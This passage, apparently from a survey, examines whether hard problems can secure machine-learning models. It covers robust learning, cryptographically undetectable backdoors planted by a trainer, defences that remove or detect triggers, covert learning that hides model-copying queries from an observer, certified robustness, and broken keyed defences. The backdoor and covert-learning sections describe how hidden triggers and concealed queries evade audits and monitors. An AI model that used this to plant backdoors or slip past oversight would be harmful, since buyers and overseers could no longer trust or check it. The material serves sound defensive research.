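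A recent positive result also depends on the input distribution. In *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026) assume that inputs are Gaussian and that, for every r, at most a fraction Kr of them lie within distance r of the boundary between the classes. Even when labels are noisy, their algorithm finds a classifier whose error is within ε of the lowest achievable by any classifier with this property. Only a fraction proportional to Kr of inputs lie within r of the learned classifier's boundary.

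The algorithm fits a polynomial to the labels. Computing how far a polynomial can rise or fall within a given distance is NP-hard, so the algorithm gives the polynomial Q an extra input a and requires, approximately and on average, that

$$\|\nabla_x Q(x,a)\| \le \frac{\partial Q}{\partial a}(x,a).$$

Moving x by a distance r can then change Q by no more than changing a by r does. So for every x′ within r of x, Q(x′, 0) lies between Q(x, −r) and Q(x, r), and the algorithm keeps these bounds close together for most inputs.

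For fixed K and ε, the running time is polynomial in the dimension d. But even for small r, the exponent is about K²/ε², up to logarithmic factors. With K = 1 and ε = 0.1, the running time is roughly d^100, so nobody could run the algorithm with this guarantee. Statistical-query lower bounds suggest that a general method can't do much better, even without the robustness requirement.

### Backdoors that no efficient audit can find

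A company that buys a model from an outside trainer might also worry that the trainer has planted a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors cannot be detected efficiently if certain problems are hard. In each case, the trainer keeps a secret key that lets its holder change the model's answer on any input by altering the input slightly.

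| Hardness assumption | What the auditor may use | Models covered | What no efficient auditor can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way functions exist, which gives digital signatures | Queries to the model | Any classifier | Find an input on which the backdoored and original models differ |
| Worst-case lattice problems are hard, which makes CLWE hard | All the weights and training data | One hidden layer of random cosine units with a trained output layer | Tell the backdoored model from an honest one |
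| Sparse PCA is hard, with planted clique as the evidence | All the weights and training data | One hidden layer of random ReLUs | Tell the backdoored model from an honest one |

The signature theorem covers every model, but it guarantees that the alteration is hidden only from an auditor who can't read the code. An auditor who reads the code might notice that someone has altered the model, but still couldn't find an input that triggers the backdoor. Unlike the other two theorems, this one also guarantees that seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones.

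The CLWE and sparse PCA theorems allow the auditor to see everything, but they apply to networks whose hidden layer stays random. In modern networks, all layers are trained, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether these backdoors could survive such training. The sparse PCA theorem also has the weakest foundation, because it relies on the hardness of planted clique, which known attacks solve in only quasi-polynomial time. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the CLWE case and found no detectable difference with ordinary statistical tests, but these tests don't show whether the underlying lattice problems are hard.

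The theorems also limit what anyone can certify about a finished model. Suppose some training method always produced classifiers with no adversarial examples. If the method had an undetectable backdoor of this type, a dishonest trainer could supply a classifier with an adversarial example near every input, and no efficient test could tell it from a robust one. The buyer could ask for a proof that the trainer used the right algorithm and data, but the proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training.

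### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A buyer may not need to detect the backdoor to defend against it. One option is to add random noise to each input several times and average the model's answers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this neutralises changes to the input that are much smaller than the noise, and that the averaged model stays accurate if the correct labels vary smoothly. More noise protects against larger changes but makes the model less accurate. The method can't recover the correct answer for an input if a dishonest trainer has corrupted the model's answers for all nearby inputs.

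In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) instead query the model at random points that may be far from the input. They use random self-reducibility, a property that lets someone compute the answer to any question from the answers to random ones. Computer scientists used it in the 1980s to correct faulty programs.

For example, suppose the correct label of a whole number x is 7x modulo 101. A model is right on 95% of inputs, but its trainer has made it answer 0 for x = 20, where the correct answer is 39. The user can recover the correct answer without knowing that 20 is a trigger. They pick a random number, say 33, and ask for the labels of 33 and 20 + 33 = 53. The model answers 29 and 68, and the difference is 39. Each query by itself is a uniformly random number, so each answer is wrong with probability at most 5%, and the difference is wrong at most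 10% of the time. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely.

Real-valued data need more care, because adding a random vector to an input may produce something unlike any normal input. Goldwasser and colleagues choose several related points so that each one looks like an ordinary input, while a linear rule's answers on them determine its answer on the original input. They have methods for three types of task:

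- If the correct labels are close to a linear function, the defender can compute a clean label for each input as it arrives.
- If they are close to a polynomial, the defender can do the same with more queries.
- If they are close to a function of bits that a few parities mostly determine, the defender can produce a whole clean model. This includes shallow decision trees and functions of only a few bits.

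The method guarantees that the cleaned labels are accurate on average and essentially the same whether or not the model had a backdoor. The defender only needs to query the model and assumes nothing about how it was made. The model must meet an accuracy requirement, which the defender can check. All the other assumptions concern the correct labels. Goldwasser and colleagues show that some such assumption is unavoidable, since no secure method works for every distribution.

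This is also the main obstacle to using the idea on photographs. There is no known way to work out the label of a street sign from the labels of a few random photographs. Rules that do allow this kind of inference are often simple enough to learn directly from data, although cleaning an existing model can take fewer resources.

Lange and colleagues describe another recent approach, testable sanitization, which works for any distribution. It takes a classifier that supposedly has few inputs near its boundary and either rejects it or outputs a similar, robust classifier. However, the distance over which robustness holds shrinks by a factor of about √d.

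### Catching the trigger when it arrives

Even if nobody can find a backdoor in the model, it may be possible to recognise an input that triggers it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, defined a game for this:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from some class of functions.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* from the distribution.
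3. The attacker chooses another function f* from the same class that gives a different answer on x* but differs from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input, or f* with x*, and has to say which.

The trigger has to be random. If the attacker could choose it, he might pick f and f* so that either could equally well be the original, and the defender could only guess.

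For a defender with unlimited time, the answer depends on the VC dimension of the class. The best probability of winning that the defender can guarantee is

$$\max\!\left(\tfrac12,\; 1-\Theta(\mathrm{VC}\cdot\varepsilon)\right).$$

The defender relearns the function from the suspicious model's answers. Suppose the VC dimension is 100 and the backdoor changes one answer in a million. The defender labels 10,000 random inputs with the model. The chance that any of these labels is a changed answer is about 1%. If none is, a good learner trained on them predicts a new label with an error of about 1%. The defender compares this prediction with the model's answer on the suspicious input and flags a disagreement. Repeating the procedure and taking a vote removes most of the errors that come from unlucky samples.

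Christiano and colleagues prove that, when computing time is limited, any class that is efficiently PAC-learnable also has an efficient defence. The converse is false, so defending can be easier than learning. For polynomial-size decision trees on uniformly random inputs, the defence takes no longer than running the tree once. But no efficient defence works for all polynomial-size circuits if certain cryptographic tools exist, mainly indistinguishability obfuscation. This tool rewrites programs so that if two programs of the same size always give the same answers, nobody can feasibly tell their rewritten versions apart.

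The assumptions here are almost the reverse of those in random self-reduction. Christiano and colleagues let the attacker choose the distribution but leave the trigger to chance. This suits a model that may misbehave on some rare occasion its maker couldn't choose in advance. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues take the distribution from nature and let the attacker choose the input, which is closer to the situation of a tax office worried about one person's return.

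### Watching queries for theft

A company with a public prediction service may try to detect people copying its model from their queries, which might use unusual inputs or follow a systematic order. *Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021) studies learners who want to hide what they are doing from an intermediary that sees every query and answer. The intermediary should learn nothing about the function being learned or the kind of rule the learner is looking for.

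*Locally Covert Learning* (Holmgren and Jawale, 2023) states the requirement more simply: an observer should not be able to efficiently learn more about the function than random examples would reveal. The paper gives a method for functions made of a few parities. The learner spreads its queries over several servers, and the method works as long as at least one server doesn't share the queries it receives. Where covert learning is possible, a provider can't infer the learner's purpose from the queries alone. Input filters face a related limit, because cryptography can disguise a harmful input so that a filter with much less computing power than the model can't recognise it.

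### Who holds the secret

In the backdoor theorems, hardness helps the attacker, the trainer who holds a secret key. Without that key, the buyer would have to solve the hard problem to find a triggered input or recognise the altered model. In covert learning, hardness likewise helps the customer sending the queries, by keeping their purpose secret from the observer.

In the tasks built by Bubeck, Lee and colleagues and by Degwekar and colleagues, the source of the data holds a secret, such as the factors of N, the key of a pseudorandom function or a list of sparse checks. Neither the attacker nor the defender knows the secret, but only the defender needs it, because the attacker just has to erase a label or flip some random bits. Hardness therefore helps the attacker again. In the signature tasks of Garg and colleagues, the source also holds the secret key, but only the attacker needs it,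 so hardness helps the defender.

In random self-reduction, the defender draws secret random numbers after the model is finished. The trainer can't plan for them, however much computing power he has, so this defence doesn't depend on any problem being hard to compute.

Giving a secret to a different party can reverse the outcome. If the data source in the pseudorandom-function task gave its key to the defender, the defender could label every example correctly even after an attacker with unlimited computing time changed up to an eighth of the example's bits.

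## Why has no hard problem yet secured a model of natural data?

The proofs described so far rely on a secret: a signing key, the factors of N or a defender's private random numbers. Photographs, recorded speech and ordinary sentences contain no such secret, and they make a reduction like Rabin's difficult in other ways.

### No definition of a mistake

Rabin's reduction produces a number, and long division shows whether it is a factor of 3233. A reduction for an image classifier would produce a picture that the model mislabels, but no formula determines the right label. Researchers instead assume that the original label stays correct if the picture changes only within a set limit. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, the usual limit lets an attacker change each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255.

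Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested this assumption in a small study. They attacked their best network and asked people to classify the pictures that fooled it. Some pictures no longer matched their original labels, including one labelled "horse" that people no longer took for a horse. The team estimates that the original label no longer fits about 10% of attacked images, so a classifier that agreed with people on every picture would fail this test about one time in ten.

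A harmful sentence is even harder to define. A worried parent and a poisoner might both ask how much of a medicine is dangerous for a toddler. If they use the same words, no function of the text alone can distinguish them.

Papernot (2018), in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, gives an informal requirement: the system should solve its task on all valid inputs and do nothing else. He knows of no way to make this precise. Privacy researchers do have a precise requirement. A training algorithm M is differentially private if, for any two datasets d and d′ that differ in one record and any set S of outcomes,

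$$\Pr[M(d)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(d')\in S].$$

Under differential privacy with ε = 0.1, one person's record can raise the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 1.105. This definition works for any kind of data because it does not depend on what a record means, unlike the question of whether a picture shows a stop sign.

Theorists can prove a good deal by assuming that this problem is solved. In *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) assume that the learner knows exactly which altered versions of each input an attacker may use. They prove that, in the worst case over attack rules and data distributions, robust learning then needs at most a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning. Their theorem doesn't bound computing time. In its exact form, the method trains a robust classifier on every subset of the training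 data, and CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images have 2^50,000 subsets.

### Nature has no key generator

RSA keys are hard to factor because software picks the primes at random. Natural data, such as street scenes, comes from a distribution that nobody designed to make a classifier's errors hard to find or to contain a trapdoor.

The signature construction avoids this by having the data source sign every input. Cameras can sign photographs too, but the signature only shows where the file came from. If someone puts stickers on a stop sign, a camera that works correctly will sign an accurate photograph of it, stickers included.

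A defender can generate some parts of the model at random, such as the frozen matrix in the hashing result. But when a trained layer misclassifies a dog as a cat, that error doesn't give a solution to any problem about the matrix.

### Training already includes the attack

In RSA, the owner and the attacker do different computations, because the owner starts from the primes. A model's trainer and its attacker do much the same thing. The trainer adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and the attacker adjusts the pixels to increase it. Adversarial training, the most successful practical defence, combines the two:

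$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

Here θ is the list of weights, L measures the error, and δ is the attacker's change to the image. The trainer has to approximate the inner maximum by attacking the model. In the common recipe that Bartoldson and colleagues follow, this takes ten attack steps on each image and multiplies the computation in a training iteration by nine.

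Adversarial training works only if finding a model's errors takes little computation. If finding them were as hard as factoring large numbers, the trainer couldn't find them either. A model protected by a hard problem would need a different training method, perhaps one in which the trainer holds a trapdoor, which is secret information that makes the problem easy to solve. Nobody has proposed such a method for natural images.

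Methods with proofs avoid running attacks but require an extremely large amount of computation by the defender. The algorithm of Lange and colleagues can learn any convex region robustly from Gaussian data, but the exponent of its running time grows in proportion to √d, where d is the number of dimensions. For a CIFAR-10 image, d is 3,072 and √d is about 55. Lange and colleagues write that robustness for large modern systems "remains far from reach".

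### Scores that guide a search

If a login page showed how many of the 128 bits in your guess at a key were right, you could change one bit at a time, keep the changes that raised the count, and find the key in about 130 tries instead of 2^128. Real ciphers give no such signal, because decrypting with a key that is wrong in one bit produces the same kind of nonsense as decrypting with a random key.

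A classifier's scores do give this kind of signal. They usually change gradually with the image, because similar images should mostly get the same label and gradient-based training needs a slope to follow.

A search for adversarial examples also has a great many to find. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started from random noise and adjusted it until a network was more than 90% confident that it belonged to a chosen class. They repeated this many times and measured how many dimensions the resulting images filled. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the images filled about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while real photographs of one class fill about 10 or 20, depending on the measure. The figure of 3,060 may be too high, since the search starts from noise that already fills every dimension and stops as soon as the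 network is confident. But across 18 networks, the images filled fewer dimensions when the network was more robust. Even the most robust networks gave confident labels to vastly more images than a person would.

A search can be hard even when it has many solutions. Every hash function that shortens its input has collisions, but nobody can find any for a good one, because near misses look no different from other failures. Defenders of classifiers have also tried to remove the signal that guides an attacker's search, by making gradients uninformative or keeping the model secret. Papernot reports that both give only limited protection. Attackers can train a copy from the model's answers, and inputs that fool the copy often fool the original. In one slide, Goldwasser asks whether prediction services create an unnecessary vulnerability by reporting confidence levels. Withholding them would make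 an attack take more queries, but nobody has proved that it would make the attack infeasible.

### What more computing buys

Lengthening an RSA key slows the attacker far more than it slows the owner. A classifier's closest equivalent to this security parameter is the amount of training, which has a much smaller effect.

The main public record is RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, which tests models with a fixed set of four attacks called AutoAttack. Its table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 when an attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255.

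| Model | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best on the leaderboard, late 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Best in a July 2026 audit | 93.6% | 75.28% |

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) audits 98 defended models, none published after 2024. On average they kept 53.44% accuracy under attack. Four published defences on the 2020 leaderboard kept less than 1.5%.

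Cryptographers usually want an attacker's chance of success to be negligible even after around 2^128 operations. The most robust CIFAR-10 model mislabels about a quarter of the test images after a routine attack, including the 6.4% it mislabels without one. The true figure may be worse because, as Salvatore and colleagues point out, measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound and someone may find a stronger attack. Honest users also get less accurate results. On unaltered images, the most robust model makes almost 13 times as many errors as the best undefended model in Bunzel's comparison, which is 99.5% accurate.

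More training improves accuracy slowly. Bartoldson and colleagues used over 10^21 training operations to reach 74% accuracy on images, and fitted curves to predict what more training would achieve. The curves level off near 90%, about the accuracy the team estimates for people. Reaching that level would take roughly 10^30 operations, about a billion times as many as they used, or 3,000 years on 25,000 graphics processors.

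Even then, the extra training would only reduce the number of images that an attack can change. It isn't known to slow attacks on the remaining images, as a security parameter would.

### What a certificate guarantees

Some defences offer certified robustness, a proof that no change to the input within a stated distance can alter the model's answer, however much computing time the attacker has. This guarantee needs no hardness assumption, so in one respect it is stronger than any in public-key cryptography.

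The most widely applicable method, randomised smoothing, is the noise defence against backdoors with a vote in place of the average. If the noise is Gaussian with width σ, and the winning label gets at least a fraction p₁ of the votes and the runner-up at most p₂, the answer can't change within a Euclidean distance of

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\Big),$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is 0.64, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, an attacker who changes every value equally reaches that distance with less than half a step out of 255.

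Larger guarantees quickly require many more votes. The votes are a sample, so even 100,000 unanimous ones show only that p₁ is very likely at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ at 99.9% confidence. Doubling the radius with the same noise would take about 5 × 10^14 unanimous votes. More noise also increases the radius, but it makes the images harder to recognise. The defender's computation therefore grows exponentially with the radius, whereas increasing a security parameter should make the attacker's computation grow that way.

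Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model labels correctly with a guarantee that no change within a given distance will alter the label. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter reached 49% in 2019 on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, at a distance of 0.5. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71% in 2022. For the CIFAR-10 rule in the table, Mark Müller and colleagues certified about 35% in 2022, with a network that labeled only 52% of unaltered images correctly.

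Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that users will read too much into such guarantees. A certificate gives the distance within which the label can't change, but doesn't show that the label is right. An altered image that the classifier already mislabels can also get a certificate, and a classifier that gave every image the same label could certify all of them. The guarantee also covers only one kind of change. A slight rotation may leave a picture recognisable but move it far outside the certified distance.

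They also point out that attackers can use certificates to learn where not to look, and recommend showing them only to trusted users, which conflicts with Kerckhoffs's principle. They acknowledge the reply that partial protection is better than none, but worry that the word "guarantee" will lead companies to neglect other precautions, and call the likely result "security theater". Their argument doesn't contradict the theorem, which says that an image's label stays correct if it starts out correct and the attacker stays within the radius, but a deployed system can't check either condition.

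### Secret keys and secret randomness

Several defences have borrowed the idea of a secret from cryptography. In 2017 Dongyu Meng and Hao Chen proposed MagNet, which cleans each input with networks picked at random from a collection, an idea they said was inspired by cryptography's use of randomness. Later that year Carlini and David Wagner fooled it on nearly every image they tried. In 2018 they and Anish Athalye tested a group of defences from newly accepted conference papers. One defence resized and padded images at random, and another switched off random parts of the network. Their attacks reduced the accuracy of both to 0%.

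MaungMaung AprilPyone and Hitoshi Kiya's defence uses a secret key to rearrange the values within small blocks of an image, both in training and in use. A block of 4 by 4 colour pixels has 48 values, which can be arranged in about 2^203 ways, so the key is longer than a 128-bit cipher's. The defence did well against gradient-based attackers who didn't know the key. In 2021, however, AprilPyone and Kiya reported that key-based defences were not effective enough against attackers who only query the model, and proposed combining several models with different keys.

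AI-Guardian, a defense from 2023, also relied on a secret transformation of its inputs. Carlini broke it that year using attack code written by GPT-4, and reported that its accuracy under attack fell from a claimed 98% to 8%.

The number of possible keys matters only if the attacker has to find the key. A reduction would prove that they do, or at least that any successful attack would solve some other hard problem, but none of these defences had one. The secure Bloom filter has such a proof, and it can scramble items with a secret permutation because it only has to recognise exact matches.

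A classifier can't use the same method, because it has to treat similar images alike. If a strong cipher scrambled every image before training, similar images would no longer look similar and the classifier would have nothing to learn from. If the classifier decrypted them first, it would make the same mistakes as before. A weaker scrambling that keeps enough structure for learning may also keep enough for an attack. Nobody has proved that this tradeoff applies to every keyed defence, but it would explain why a long key gave so little protection.

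RobustBench does not accept defences that use randomness, because they often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the model much more robust. It makes an exception in principle for methods with concrete proofs, such as randomised smoothing. In 2018, Goldwasser listed the related question of whether it matters that the randomness used in training stays secret, which is still open for trained networks in general.

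### An attack that costs a fixed power more

Goldwasser's call for fine-grained hardness suggests a more modest goal, such as making an attack cost the square of what the defence costs.

Ralph Merkle showed in the 1970s how two people can share a secret with far less work than an eavesdropper needs to find it. Suppose Alice writes a million puzzles, each of which takes a million steps to solve and contains a serial number and a secret key. Bob picks one at random, solves it and announces the serial number. Alice looks up the matching key, and the two now share a secret. An eavesdropper doesn't know which puzzle has that serial number, so on average she has to solve half of them, which takes 5 × 10^11 steps, while Alice and Bob each need about a million.

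With a billion puzzles of a billion steps each, Bob's work takes about a second on a computer that does a billion steps per second. The eavesdropper needs 16 years on the same computer, or 14 hours on 10,000 of them. To force her to do 2^128 steps, Alice and Bob would each have to do about 2^64, which would take almost 600 years at that speed. Boaz Barak and Mohammad Mahmoody proved in 2009 that no key exchange can have more than a quadratic gap if its only source of hardness is a random function that everyone can query.

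Fine-grained cryptography is an attempt to get such gaps from problems that already have polynomial-time algorithms. In the orthogonal vectors problem, you look for a pair of bit strings, one from each of two lists of n strings, with no 1 in the same position. Comparing every pair takes about n² steps, and researchers conjecture that no algorithm has a noticeably smaller exponent when the strings are long enough. In 2017 Marshall Ball, Alon Rosen, Manuel Sabin and Prashant Vasudevan constructed problems that are hard on average if orthogonal vectors is hard in the worst case. They used these problems for proofs of work, which show that someone has spent computing time, but found evidence that their approach wouldn't give a one-way function. In 2019 Rio LaVigne, Andrea Lincoln and Virginia Vassilevska Williams built a key exchange with a gap similar to Merkle's, but they had to assume that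 finding cliques whose edge weights add up to zero is hard on average.

These foundations may have weakened. The main reason to believe the orthogonal vectors conjecture is that a stronger form of the Exponential Time Hypothesis implies it. If OpenAI's claimed refutation of the hypothesis is correct, the stronger form is also false, although the conjecture could still be true.

Theorists have applied fine-grained complexity to learning, but mostly to show that honest computations are slow. In 2017, Arturs Backurs, Piotr Indyk and Ludwig Schmidt proved under the same stronger hypothesis that some standard methods need nearly quadratic time in the number of training examples. The quadratic gap in the theorem of Głuch and colleagues comes from game theory, not from a computational problem whose running-time exponent is known. No published classifier for natural data appears to have a proof that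 attacking it takes polynomially more time than using it.

How useful such a classifier would be depends on whether an attack takes the square of the operations needed to label an image or the square of those needed to train the model. If labelling one image takes 10^10 operations, an attack would take 10^20, or about 28 hours on a graphics processor doing 10^15 operations per second. This might deter a spammer who needs thousands of images, but not someone who needs one. Training the 74% model took over 10^21 operations, and the square of that is 10^42, or about 2^140, which would be enough for any purpose. But the attacker starts with a finished model, so it is hard to see why an attack should take more operations than training did.

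### Reasons for optimism

Cryptography was once in a similar position. On her slides, Goldwasser describes the field at the 1981 Crypto conference as exciting, informal and "art rather than a science". A year later, she and Silvio Micali defined what it means for a ciphertext to reveal nothing about a message to an efficient attacker, and proofs of security followed. Papernot gives the later example of TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, which benefited as its designers relied more on formal analysis. He suggests that machine-learning models might be easier to specify than ordinary software because so much of a model is already mathematics, but that the lack of precise bounds on how well a model will do on new data may prevent this.

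The comparison is limited because Goldwasser and Micali's definition, like differential privacy, doesn't depend on what the data mean. Theorists often define robustness by treating human judgement as a black box that returns the correct label. This requires people to agree on the label, and they sometimes disagree when an input has been changed almost as much as the definition allows.

For narrow tasks, a partial specification may be enough. In 2017, Katz and colleagues verified networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. The inputs are a few numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its speed, so engineers can write down exactly what the network must never do in a given situation. But verifying such a property gives an unconditional guarantee and needs no hard problem. A hard problem is also unnecessary when each answer is easy to check. If a model writes a mathematical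 proof in a formal language, a proof checker can reject any error, whatever its cause.

A hard problem would be most useful where a mistake has a precise definition but nobody can check for it efficiently. Virus detection, which Goldwasser lists among the applications at risk, partly fits. The question of whether a program will encrypt its user's files is precise, but no algorithm can answer it for every program.
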